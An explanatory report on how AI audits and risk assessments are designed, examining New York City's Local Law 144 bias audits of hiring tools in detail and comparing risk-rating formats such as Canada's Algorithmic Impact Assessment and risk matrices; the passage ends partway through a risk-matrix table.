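# Granularity and Format in AI Risk Assessments and Audits

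## What are AI audits and risk assessments supposed to achieve?

An AI risk assessment is a structured judgement of what harm an AI system could cause, how likely and severe that harm is, and what is being done about it. The company that builds or uses the system often makes the assessment itself. An AI audit examines a system, process or organisation against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Both practices borrow from older fields, above all financial auditing, and now cover everything from software that sorts job applications to the most capable general-purpose models. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil-liberties nonprofit, says in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* that a growing number of policymakers, industry leaders and advocates want independent assessment.

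Audits and risk assessments are distinct from evaluation and assurance. An evaluation measures how a system behaves, usually by setting it tasks and scoring the answers. An auditor may use the score as evidence, but it is not enough to support a conclusion by itself. Assurance is the justified confidence that a reader gains from somebody's checking, and its level depends on how much evidence the checker obtained. Practitioners do not keep to these meanings. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) found people using "auditing", "impact assessment", "red-teaming" and "evaluation" interchangeably in some places and as quite distinct terms in others. If a law requires only "red-teaming", which means attacking a system to provoke bad behaviour, the company can choose which kind to do. A team hoping to discover unforeseen harms needs a wide mix of testers who are free to choose their own methods, while a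 team checking whether one safeguard holds needs specialists, and probably a fixed protocol and a definition of the failure they are looking for.

Audits are also classified by who conducts them. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) calls an audit first-party when a company's own staff carry it out, second-party when a contractor does, and third-party when the auditor has no contractual relationship with the company. Most policy writing uses "third-party" more loosely. In the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the term covers any organisation outside the developer or deployer, so a third-party auditor may well be paid by the company it audits. When pymetrics, a company that screens job candidates, promoted a study of its software as a "third-party audit", researchers objected in an open letter that pymetrics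 had paid for the study and that several of its employees were co-authors.

### The parts of an audit

Every audit has an object, criteria, evidence, a conclusion and a reader. Each of these five elements involves two design choices, granularity and format. Granularity is how finely the element is divided, and format is the prescribed structure of an assessment, report or verdict.

An audit of a tool that scores job applications could cover the scoring model alone, or the model together with the employer's cut-off score and the recruiters who can overrule it. It could also cover the vendor's product in general, or that product as one employer uses it for one kind of job. A form with a single box for "system audited" will not show which of these the auditor chose.

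The criteria for auditing a hiring tool might require it to pass men and women at similar rates, or to measure what the job requires. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, finds the second requirement in US civil rights law. Charlotte Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces that law. A tool that picked applicants by coin toss would meet the first requirement but fail the second. Criteria can also be coarse ("the system is fair") or fine enough that two auditors would apply them in the same way.

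Auditors can gather evidence by reading code, running tests, examining past decisions or interviewing people. The academics who audited pymetrics examined its code and tested how it performed on deliberately biased data. ORCAA, a consultancy, audited the rival firm HireVue by reviewing documents and interviewing people inside and outside the company. Costanza-Chock and colleagues describe these as different methodologies, and a reader who knows only that both companies "had an audit" cannot compare them. Whatever the method, the evidence may be limited. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) complain in *The Law of Evaluation* that assessors of high-stakes AI often rely on fixed test sets, internal demonstrations and short trials, which reveal little about how a system performs in real use or whom it affects.

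The conclusion of an audit or risk assessment can be one word, a grade or a list of findings. For a hiring tool, it can cover all applicants together or each group and job separately, and that choice can determine whether the tool passes. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports a Stanford study in which hiring tools could pass bias audits while still discriminating by race and role.

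What an audit should achieve also depends on who reads it. An employer choosing a product wants a short report that is easy to compare with others, a regulator wants enough detail to check the work, and a rejected applicant wants to know whether they have grounds for complaint. HireVue required a non-disclosure agreement to see its final audit report, which largely limited its readers to people willing to sign one.

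### Four promised results

People who call for audits expect them to do up to four things: detect problems, lead companies to correct their conduct or behave better in the first place, show outsiders how far to trust a system, and ensure that someone answers for any harm. An audit can achieve some of these without the others. In 2018 Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. The review detected a problem and the company acted on it, but internal reviews of this kind seldom reach the public. Journalists at the news organisation ProPublica showed that a tool for scoring defendants' risk of reoffending falsely flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. Their findings reached a very large public, but they had no power to make the vendor change anything.

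Bogen similarly sorts the goals of assessment into informing, evaluating, communicating and changing behaviour. She also notes that nearly all of these goals rest on the assumption that the findings will somehow lead institutions to reduce the risk, but people differ dramatically in how they expect this to happen. Some advocates count on customers to avoid a badly rated product. Others want to block a product from the market until it passes, or to give lawyers evidence for a case.

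These goals can require conflicting design choices. Holding a company to account requires precise criteria and findings that will stand up to challenge, while detecting unknown problems requires freedom to explore. Publishing findings informs outsiders, but it may also make a company's staff less willing to look for problems or write down what they find.

### Rituals of verification

Doubts about whether auditing works predate AI. Power (1999), in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*, traced the rise of auditing to political demands for accountability and control, and argued that these demands fit poorly with what auditors can do. He saw governance shifting from direct control towards supervision through regulators and organisations' own internal controls. An outside checker can rarely observe the quality of teaching or medical care directly, so the organisation produces things the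 checker can inspect, such as records, indicators and documented procedures. In its summary of this research, LSE, where Power is an accounting professor, describes organisations adopting quantitative performance measures to make themselves "auditable". The auditor's check of the records reassures everyone, but the activity itself may go unexamined while staff shift their effort towards whatever the records capture.

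On the day his pamphlet *The Audit Explosion* came out, Power wrote in The Independent that strict external oversight was necessary against fraud and waste. He objected that Britain had extended a narrow conception of audit too far and let it displace other kinds of accountability, including local and face-to-face ones. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, he later asked why auditing keeps expanding despite its critics. His answer centres on the audit trail, the chain of records that lets a checker retrace what happened, because keeping such a trail shapes the outlook of the people who do it.

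Power's thesis is limited as a guide to AI audits because it explains how empty audits can survive but not how to tell them from useful ones. Power cared more about how the idea of audit spreads than about what auditors do in a particular case.

Goodman and Trehu (2022), in *AI Audit Washing and Accountability*, come closer to the particular case. Audit-washing, in this paper for the German Marshall Fund, is what happens when a company takes credit for an inadequate audit, or for one without clear standards, and so gives false assurance that it complies with laws or norms. The word follows "greenwashing". Goodman and Trehu think the vagueness of "audit" makes this easy, and they want any audit requirement to settle four matters:

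- **Who** conducts the audit, with what qualifications, independence and access to data?
- **What** does the auditor examine, and at which stage of the system's life?
- **Why** is the audit taking place: to check compliance with a law, say, or to confirm that the system works as its maker claims?
- **How** does the auditor proceed, by what method and against what standard?

Goodman and Trehu ask who audits, what they audit, why and how of a bill proposed in Washington, DC in 2021. The bill would require businesses to audit their own algorithms for discrimination in areas such as jobs, credit and housing, and to report each year to the attorney general. Self-auditing is ordinarily weak. The audits would cover the data and the algorithm's outputs, but apparently not the people who act on them. Their purpose is very clear, because civil rights law already defines and prohibits the wrong, but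 the bill does not specify a method. Goodman and Trehu nevertheless allow that self-auditing might be enough here because the legal standard is so clear, and they expect different effects where people understand the harm less well. A clear standard can therefore partly make up for a lack of independence, provided that somebody competent reads the reports.

They also describe harms that even an honest audit can cause. An auditor who tests a hiring tool for bias tacitly accepts the tool's premise and may make pseudo-science look respectable. The auditor's standard can also become a ceiling, because companies have little reason to exceed it.

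### Scope and independence

Bogen's survey arranges assessments along two axes. One is scope, or how specific the assessor's question is. She divides scope into four bands, illustrated here with a hiring tool.

| Scope | What the assessor does | With a hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Looks for harms without a fixed list | Asks applicants and recruiters what has gone wrong |
| Structured | Works through a defined set of harms | Considers discrimination, privacy and security in turn |
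| Focused | Investigates one harm, ideally by several methods | Studies how disabled applicants fare |
| Specific | Compares one measurement with a set requirement | Calculates selection rates for men and women |

Narrow questions give answers that people can act on. For example, a regulator can order a fix or refuse market access when a number crosses a set threshold. But an assessor who computes only one number will not discover a harm that nobody had thought of. Exploratory work can find such harms, though its results are harder to defend as rigorous, and a company that explores its own product can easily avoid embarrassing topics.

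The other axis is independence, which depends on how much the examined company controls which systems the assessor sees, which questions the assessor may ask and what becomes public. Insiders have access, while outsiders can speak freely but may lack the technical details, or even the logs that would show whether the company's data are accurate. Specificity and independence can vary separately. *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, a talk by Bogen (2025), places New York City's hiring-tool law at high specificity and medium to high independence, which suits it to comparing organisations but not to finding new forms of discrimination. When companies red-team their own models before release, the questions are broad and there is little independence, but the testing happens early enough to change the design.

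At companies developing the most capable models, internal teams typically assess first what a model can do and then how well its safeguards work, according to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body. Outside assessors may confirm or supplement either stage "where appropriate", which gives the developer considerable discretion.

By September 2026, proposals to strengthen the position of outsiders ranged from having private organisations certify models to having a government body approve them before release. The Center for Democracy and Technology warned that month that a poorly built system of third-party assessment could overlook the most consequential mechanisms of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than people. If lawmakers make an audit a condition of immunity from liability, for example, a lenient certificate could leave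 an injured person worse off than no certificate.

### A test for ceremonial audits

A ceremonial audit meets its formal requirements but could not have detected or changed what it was meant to address. Readers can recognise one by asking whether the audit could have produced an unfavourable result, and whether that result would have had any consequences.

Google's privacy assessment does poorly on the first count. When the US Federal Trade Commission settles a privacy case, it often requires the company to obtain an outside assessment, and the assessor checks the company against the company's own goals instead of an external standard. Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance. Goodman and Trehu, citing the legal scholar Chris Hoofnagle, report that during the same period courts had ruled against Google in cases suggesting that it had violated federal wiretapping law.

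Facebook's civil rights audit of 2020 shows that an audit can go against the company that commissioned it. The auditors wrote that some of Facebook's decisions were "significant setbacks for civil rights". Facebook, however, decided how to respond. It had hired a senior civil rights official, and one of the auditors later defended the audit's "tangible outcomes", but Facebook's chief operating officer said that the company would not make every change the auditors called for, and nobody could compel it to.

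The Netherlands Court of Audit did better on the first question. It published its criteria in 2021, applied them to nine government algorithms and reported in March 2022 that six had failed. But it was auditing the state's own systems, with access that a private company might not grant.

An audit is a formality if a bad system would also have passed it. Outsiders can seldom tell this from the verdict alone, since a good system should pass a rigorous audit too. Bogen advises evaluators to define the threshold that would worry them before they run the test. In her talk, she also asks for the consequences of a finding to be set out in advance, because she has seen companies carry on regardless after assessors identified a problem. If both are written down before the work begins, even a reader who never sees the evidence can tell what would have counted as failure and who would have had to act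 on it.

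## What happened when New York City prescribed a bias audit?

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require companies to commission independent bias audits of hiring software. The City Council passed Local Law 144 in late 2021, and enforcement began on 5 July 2023. The city specified in unusual detail which groups to compare, which formula to use, which columns to include in the table and where to publish it. Researchers have since collected the audit reports and interviewed the people who wrote them, and state auditors have examined the city's enforcement.

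### What the law requires

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) prohibits employers and employment agencies in the city from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The law defines a bias audit as an impartial evaluation that includes, at least, a test for disparate impact. A tool has a disparate impact when one group does substantially worse than another, even if nobody intended it.

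The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) specifies when an employer's software needs an audit. The software must produce a simplified output, such as a score, tag or ranking, and a computer must have determined at least some of the inputs or their weights. The employer must also rely on that output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement. The same product can therefore require an audit at one employer but not at another.

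The auditor must not have helped to build, sell or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor must not work for the employer or vendor, or hold a financial interest in either. The auditor calculates results for men and women, for seven categories of race and ethnicity from federal reporting forms, and for the 14 combinations of the two. The employer must then post a summary on the employment pages of its website, with the source of the data, the number of applicants whose sex or race is unknown, and the date it began using the tool. It must also tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it on them, but it need not offer them an alternative.

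An auditor may leave a group out of the main comparison if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but must justify the omission and still publish the group's size and success rate. The city's rules also explicitly prohibit auditors from filling gaps with inferred demographic data, such as an ethnicity guessed from an applicant's surname, according to *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), a study based on interviews with people in the new auditing trade.

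### Impact ratios and the missing pass mark

A group's selection rate is the number of its members whom the tool moves forward, divided by the number who applied. If 100 Hispanic women apply and 40 get an interview, their selection rate is 40%. The impact ratio compares that rate with the best rate achieved by any group:

> impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

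A ratio of 1.00 means the group did as well as the most successful one. For tools that give scores instead of decisions, auditors replace the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of a group scoring above the median of the whole sample.

US employers have long used impact ratios because of the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) explains that an employer with a lower ratio may still be acting lawfully if, for example, the tool measures something the job requires, and that an employer with a higher ratio may still lose a discrimination case. Critics consider the 0.8 threshold arbitrary.

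Local Law 144 uses this arithmetic but not the threshold, and it sets no other pass mark. Under this law, an employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.3 must publish the figure and may then keep using the tool. In an example from the city's final rule, an imaginary employer scores applicants for "culture fit". Women have a ratio of 0.82 against men, but white applicants have 0.58 against Hispanic applicants, and Asian women have 0.33 against Hispanic men. The employer has still met the audit requirement. Other discrimination laws apply, but somebody would have to bring a case under them.

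The statute lets auditors test for more than race and sex, but nearly all the audits examined in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covered only those required categories, with nothing on age, disability or pregnancy. The team, from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and three universities, collected every audit it could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. It found 44 reports covering 116 audits, each of one tool for one kind of position. The legal minimum had become standard practice, which is consistent with Goodman and Trehu's warning about standards turning into ceilings.

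### Why the combined groups matter

The requirement to combine sex with race is the best part of the design. Suppose a tool screens 300 applicants from two racial groups. It selects 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women from group A, and 27 of 50 men and 15 of 50 women from group B.

| Comparison | Group | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By race | Group A | 100 of 200 | 50% | 1.00 |
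| | Group B | 42 of 100 | 42% | 0.84 |
| By sex | Men | 77 of 150 | 51.3% | 1.00 |
| | Women | 65 of 150 | 43.3% | 0.84 |
| Combined | Men of group B | 27 of 50 | 54% | 1.00 |
| | Men of group A | 50 of 100 | 50% | 0.93 |
| | Women of group A | 50 of 100 | 50% | 0.93 |
| | Women of group B | 15 of 50 | 30% | 0.56 |

An auditor who looked only at race would find an impact ratio of 0.84, and so would one who looked only at sex. Both figures pass the four-fifths rule. Yet women of group B succeed little more than half as often as men of the same group. The separate audits miss this gap because the men's high rate raises the average for group B, and the rate for women of group A raises the average for women.

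Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the published audits. All of these ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone.

Dividing candidates into finer groups makes the ratios less reliable, because each group holds fewer people. In the city's illustration of a tool that selects candidates, the only ratio below 0.8 is 0.79, for Native American women, of whom the tool selected 7 of 17. Had it selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. The formula makes the problem worse by comparing every group with the one that has the highest observed rate. When an auditor compares 14 groups, some of them tiny, chance may inflate the top rate considerably, which makes every other group look worse than it should. One auditor complained to Groves and colleagues that older practice fixed the protected group before anyone saw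 the data, and that choosing the reference group afterwards ruined the statistics.

The city's 2% provision is a crude way to deal with small numbers. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, compared it with census figures for New York. Native American men and women each make up about 0.1% of the city's population, and Pacific Islanders make up even less. Men of two or more races make up 1.6% and women 1.8%, so if an applicant pool mirrored the city, an auditor could omit both groups, although together they exceed 3%. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, whose company Eticas.ai sells software for these audits, want the provision abolished.

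That goes too far if it means publishing ratios based on seventeen people without any warning. But the cut-off should be a minimum number of people rather than a percentage, because the statistical difficulty comes from small numbers. A group that makes up 1% of 100,000 applicants contains 1,000 people, which is plenty for a comparison, while 3% of 200 applicants is only six people. Readers can also calculate some of the omitted ratios themselves, since the rule requires auditors to publish the excluded group's selection rate, which can be divided by the highest group's rate.

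Auditors did not apply even this one-line formula consistently. By definition, no impact ratio can exceed 1.00, yet 54% of the audits in Gerchick and colleagues' collection contained at least one that did, mostly because auditors differed over which groups could serve as the basis for comparison.

### One cut-off for every scored tool

To audit a tool that scores candidates, an auditor needs a cut-off between success and failure. The city first proposed comparing average scores, but its final rule set the cut-off at the median. The scoring rate therefore treats every employer as if it advanced the top half of its applicants, although an employer with 200 applicants for one post would advance far fewer.

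Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, showed that an impact ratio based on the median can conceal large differences between groups. In one of their theoretical examples, two groups have the same average score of 50, but one group's scores cluster near the middle and the other's spread widely. Half of each group scores above 50, so the impact ratio is 1.00. If the standard deviations are 5 and 15 and the employer interviews only people who score above 65, about 16% of the widely spread group will get through, compared with about 0.1% of the clustered group. With a low cut-off, the clustered group has the advantage instead, but the impact ratio in the audit is still 1.00.

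They then analyzed real scores for 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company, which had trained ten models and passed candidates who scored above 50 out of 100. Testing each model by sex and by ethnicity gave 20 comparisons. In four of them, the median and the company's actual cut-off gave different results under the four-fifths rule, and in three of those four, using the median missed a disparity.

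Two of those three misses were substantial. For candidates of two or more ethnicities, the ratio dropped from 0.85 at the median to 0.75 at the real cut-off in one model, and from 0.88 to 0.78 in another. The third was a drop from 0.80 to 0.79 for Black candidates, essentially a rounding difference. In the fourth disagreement, using the median produced a false alarm about Asian candidates. The theoretical flaw therefore does occur in practice, but it changed the verdict only occasionally in this dataset.

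Filippi and colleagues propose two measures that use the whole range of scores. Let *D(p)* be a group's impact ratio when the employer rejects a proportion *p* of all applicants. The first measure is the average of *D(p)* as *p* runs from 0 to 1, and the second is the share of values of *p* at which *D(p)* is at least 0.8. The average is a weak remedy, since it is 0.83 and 0.84 in the two clear cases, above their suggested threshold of 0.8. The share-based measure flags both cases, but they say it also generally flags more often than the other measures. They accept that the auditor should use the employer's cut-off where it is known, and this seems the better rule for most audits. However, it would require a separate calculation for each employer, which the city's rules on data discourage.

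### Who decides whether the law applies

A better formula would not have helped where there was no report. In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for audits as a job seeker might. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, checking its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Of the 267 advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted a report and 12 had posted a notice. Only 11 employers had published both.

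Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no evidence of compliance and cannot tell whether the law applied. They give seven possible explanations for a missing document. The employer may use no such tool, or may not have heard of the law. It may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or it may still be looking for an auditor. It may have paid for an audit and withheld the result, sent its notices privately by email or post, or put the documents where hardly anyone will find them. Some of these are violations and some are not, and an outsider cannot tell them apart, so the study does not show that some 95% of employers were breaking the law.

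The researchers wrote to the employers to check. Of the 26 that completed the survey, 23 replied that the law did not apply to them. The response was tiny, and the sample leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, so neither figure describes the city as a whole. But a larger survey of websites could not solve the underlying problem, because whether the law applies depends on how heavily an employer relies on a tool, and only the employer knows that.

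The city kept this discretion in the rules despite objections. Groves and colleagues read the 46 public comments on the last draft, which came from software vendors, law firms, auditors and civil-society groups, including some of the study's authors. Vendors and hiring platforms called the law too broad and burdensome. Civil-society groups asked the city to drop the condition that a tool must "substantially assist" a decision, warning that employers would use it to declare themselves exempt. The city kept the condition, and several of the auditors interviewed for the study later described it as a large loophole.

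Employers also have a reason to withhold bad results. The city can fine them up to $1,500 a day for each violation, whereas publishing a ratio below 0.8 could draw the attention of the federal employment regulator or lead to a private lawsuit. A lawyer might sensibly advise a client to risk the fine. The published results in the Cornell study fit this explanation, since only nine of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. This evidence does not prove selective publication, and Wright and colleagues do not say that it does, but it is a good reason to distrust any average of the published audits.

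Finding nine low ratios out of 386 is compatible with Gerchick and colleagues' finding that 53% of audits contained at least one, because the first figure counts ratios and the second counts audits. The students found 13 distinct reports, with about 30 ratios in each, so the nine low ratios could be spread across as many as nine of them. Gerchick and colleagues also worked with a larger and later collection. A company can truthfully advertise that nearly all its ratios exceed 0.8 even when one group of applicants fares badly.

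### Whose applicants the figures describe

An employer can post a bias audit that uses the correct formula but draws on data about people who never applied to that employer. The city allows auditors to pool data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer may rely on the pooled audit if it contributed any of its own data or has never used the tool before.

Pooling data from several employers can hide a disparity at one of them. Suppose a large employer uses a tool on 1,000 men and 1,000 women and advances 500 of each. A smaller employer uses the same tool for different jobs, on 100 men and 100 women, and advances 50 men and 20 women. The smaller employer's impact ratio for women is 0.40, but the pooled ratio is 0.95 (520 of 1,100 women against 550 of 1,100 men), and both employers can post that figure. Pooling can also create a disparity when each employer advances men and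 women at the same rate. If women apply mainly to an employer that advances 10% of all applicants, and men mainly to one that advances 50%, the pooled ratio for women will be low.

Readers usually cannot tell how much of this has happened. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in separate places without explanation, which they call silent duplicates. Reports on HireVue's tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to share some underlying analyses. The city's rules may well permit this. But someone applying to JetBlue would want to know how JetBlue's use of the tool treats applicants, and a shared figure cannot show that.

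An auditor may use invented or specially collected "test data" when too little real data exists for a statistically significant audit. About 16% of the reports used test data, and Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the type of data in another 9%. One audit generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Another used test data that gave every group exactly the same selection rate. Neither result has any evident connection to how the tool treats real people. A biased tool would have passed just as easily, so both audits fail the test for ceremonial audits.

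Even real data may be incomplete, because many applicants do not state their race or sex. At least some of this information was missing in 83% of the audits, and in several the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the published ratios could lie below 0.8 in the extreme case where the missing applicants all belonged to a single group and had all succeeded or all failed. If the missing applicants instead resembled the known ones in race and sex, the share falls to 28%. Some of the tables therefore establish little, because their ratios depend heavily on what is assumed about the missing applicants.

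The ban on inferred data makes these gaps harder to fill. The ban has a sound purpose, since a guess based on a name will often be wrong, especially in a city as mixed as New York. According to Groves and colleagues, some auditors still inferred race and sex from names. One client with no gender data assumed an even split because the national population is roughly half male and half female.

Auditors also depend on others for data. The law binds employers, but the vendor often holds the records, and several auditors described vendors that resisted or cited non-disclosure agreements. One auditor admitted that the rules give so little guidance on sampling that a dishonest colleague could easily pick rows that would give "stellar results". Galdon Clavell and González Sendino add that auditors don't have to use data from recent applicants or applicants from New York. They suggest that regulators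 re-examine a small random share of audited systems in depth, running each system to check that the data submitted for the audit were real. That would probably prevent more cherry-picking than requiring another column, since every column depends on the same unverified records.

### Enforcement by complaint

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller judged the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations.

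Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 possible violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. (They write for DCI Consulting Group, which produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection.) The violations remain unconfirmed, and the department has declined to investigate all of them fully. State and city officials reviewed the same companies' public reports, so lack of access to the tools cannot explain the difference in their findings. The department had written a workbook for such reviews but did not use it or ask the city's technology office for help. It had the prescribed tables to review, but nobody closely checked whether their contents met the rules.

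The 32 companies came from lists that Cornell and the ACLU had compiled of employers with published audits. Even a perfect review of them would have missed the larger problem, which was employers that had posted nothing.

The department relied on complaints from the public to catch such employers. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 information line, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. Few people complained in any case, probably because applicants who see no notice have no way of knowing that a tool was involved. Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it had this power and rarely used it.

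The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to work mainly from complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising better routing of complaints, more technical help and closer review of the audits. It refused to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. If the department follows this plan, it will review published audits more closely, but employers that publish nothing will still face little risk of enforcement.

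### What the law achieved

The 16 auditors and other practitioners whom Groves and colleagues interviewed mostly approved of the law's aims but thought it worked badly. One compared it to the first pancake, which always comes out awful but makes the later ones possible. They did see effects inside companies. Clients who at first insisted that the auditor must have received the wrong data sometimes came to accept the result. Some clients had no document describing their AI system until the audit produced one, which allowed staff outside the technical teams to join the discussion. These accounts may be somewhat optimistic, because they come from people who sell such services and who found the advisory work more lucrative than the audits. They are still plausible, because a company cannot fill in the table without finding out which tools it uses and what happens to its applicants.

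One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in New York City, though it used them elsewhere. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that other employers did the same, even without enforcement. It is hard to know whether applicants benefited, because human recruiters can also discriminate and no law requires employers to publish impact ratios for human recruiters' decisions.

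The law also made public the evidence that researchers have used to criticise it. Because the city specified the table, Gerchick and colleagues could combine the work of 11 auditors in one dataset, which they could not have done with 44 free-form essays. Building the dataset took six researchers hundreds of hours, because the city keeps no central collection, the reports come in many file formats, and some employers overwrote old audits with new ones. Their ten recommendations include a public repository, machine-readable files with a version number for each tool, and registration of an audit before the employer may use the tool. They would also require data on the cut-offs employers actually use. They leave the harder job of auditing the whole hiring process, including the people who act on the scores, for later work.

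Nobody has shown that discrimination in hiring fell. The audits cannot show whether it did, because there is no record of which employers use these tools and few results are comparable from one year to the next. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) has since ordered a study of how algorithmic tools, including automated employment decision tools, affect employees.

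## How finely should risks be rated?

New York's bias audits report numbers but no overall verdict. Many AI risk assessments instead use a label such as "high risk" without giving a number. Assessors have five main ways to express a risk.

| Form | What the assessor judges | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Which description in a law or policy fits the system | "High-risk" |
| Questionnaire score | The answers to fixed questions, each worth some points | "Level II" |
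| Matrix | One band for likelihood and one for severity | "Medium" |
| Capability threshold | Whether a model can do a specified dangerous thing | Crossed or not crossed |
| Numerical estimate | Probabilities and amounts of harm, with ranges | "A 10% chance of more than $1 billion in damage this year" |

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that risk management standards allow risks to be rated in words, numbers or a mixture, depending on context and purpose. The purpose is usually to make a decision, such as whether to ban a system, who must review it or which danger to tackle first. A rating scale is detailed enough if it separates cases that call for different decisions.

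### Tiers and points

The European Union's AI Act sorts systems into risk categories. It bans some uses as an "unacceptable risk", which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes as a legal recognition that mitigation is not enough for certain applications. The Act places duties on "high-risk" uses, including hiring, and far fewer on most other systems. The category depends mainly on what a system is for, so a company can often work it out before testing. But a carefully built hiring tool and a badly biased one are both high-risk. The category helps a regulator choose which products to examine, but someone still has to find out how dangerous each one is.

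Canada's federal government rates its own systems with a questionnaire. A department that wants software to make or support decisions about people must complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The tool has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The department answers them itself, at the start of design and again before launch, and publishes the final results. Three calculations turn the answers into a level:

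1. Add up the risk points to get the raw impact score.
2. Add up the mitigation points. If they reach 80% of the maximum, take 15% off the raw score.
3. Express the result as a percentage of the maximum risk score. Up to 25% is Level I, up to 50% Level II, up to 75% Level III, and anything higher Level IV.

Suppose a system for screening benefit claims gets 90 of a possible 169 risk points, or 53%, which makes it Level III. If the department also earns 62 mitigation points, the score drops to 76.5, or 45%, and the system becomes Level II. With 61 mitigation points, the score isn't reduced and the system stays at Level III.

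The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* attaches duties to each level. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the government amended the directive in June 2025. Before then, the main differences between levels were these:

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
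| Final decision | Software may decide alone | Software may decide alone | A person must decide | A person must decide |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | The department's deputy head | The Treasury Board |

Under those rules, a single mitigation point would have determined whether a person had to make the final decision in the benefits example. Any system of levels has thresholds where a small difference in score changes the requirements, but this one combines two, because the discount for mitigation is also all or nothing.

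The weights matter as much as the cut-offs. Questions about data carry up to 55 points, slightly more than the 52 for the system's impact on people's rights, health, income and so on. A system with the worst possible answers on impact and on the type of decision, but no points elsewhere, would score 60 points, or 36%, and be rated Level II, "moderate impact". No real system is likely to have that profile, but reassuring answers about data or project management can lower the overall rating of a system with alarming answers about harm.

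Departments are instructed to choose the option with the lowest score when they don't know an answer. This is strict for mitigation, because a safeguard that nobody can confirm earns no points. But it is lenient for risk, because a department that has never looked into a danger gets the same points as one that has investigated and found none. Giving unknown risks the highest score would be better, since departments would then have a reason to investigate them.

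The tool's main strength is that readers can see the answers behind a rating. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a model that helps to organise employment insurance work show 30 risk points and 29 mitigation points. This put the model at Level I, which requires neither expert review nor notice to claimants. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* makes review compulsory from Level II upwards. The published results run to 20 pages, so an outsider who doubts the level can look for the answer that produced it. Levels are harder to compare over time because the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has lengthened the questionnaire, which earlier had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions.

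### How a matrix can reverse a ranking

An assessor using a risk matrix picks only a band for likelihood and a band for severity, and the cell where they meet gives the rating. Organisations of all kinds use these grids, often coloured green, yellow and red. In 2008 the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox studied their mathematics and found that they can rank risks in the wrong order.

A two-by-two matrix is enough to show this. Suppose probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, with a cutoff at 0.5 on each scale. A risk is high if it exceeds 0.5 on both scales, medium if it exceeds 0.5 on one, and low otherwise. Expected loss, the average harm, is probability multiplied by severity.

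| Risk | Probability | Severity | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.95 | Medium | 0.43 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.55 | High | 0.30 |

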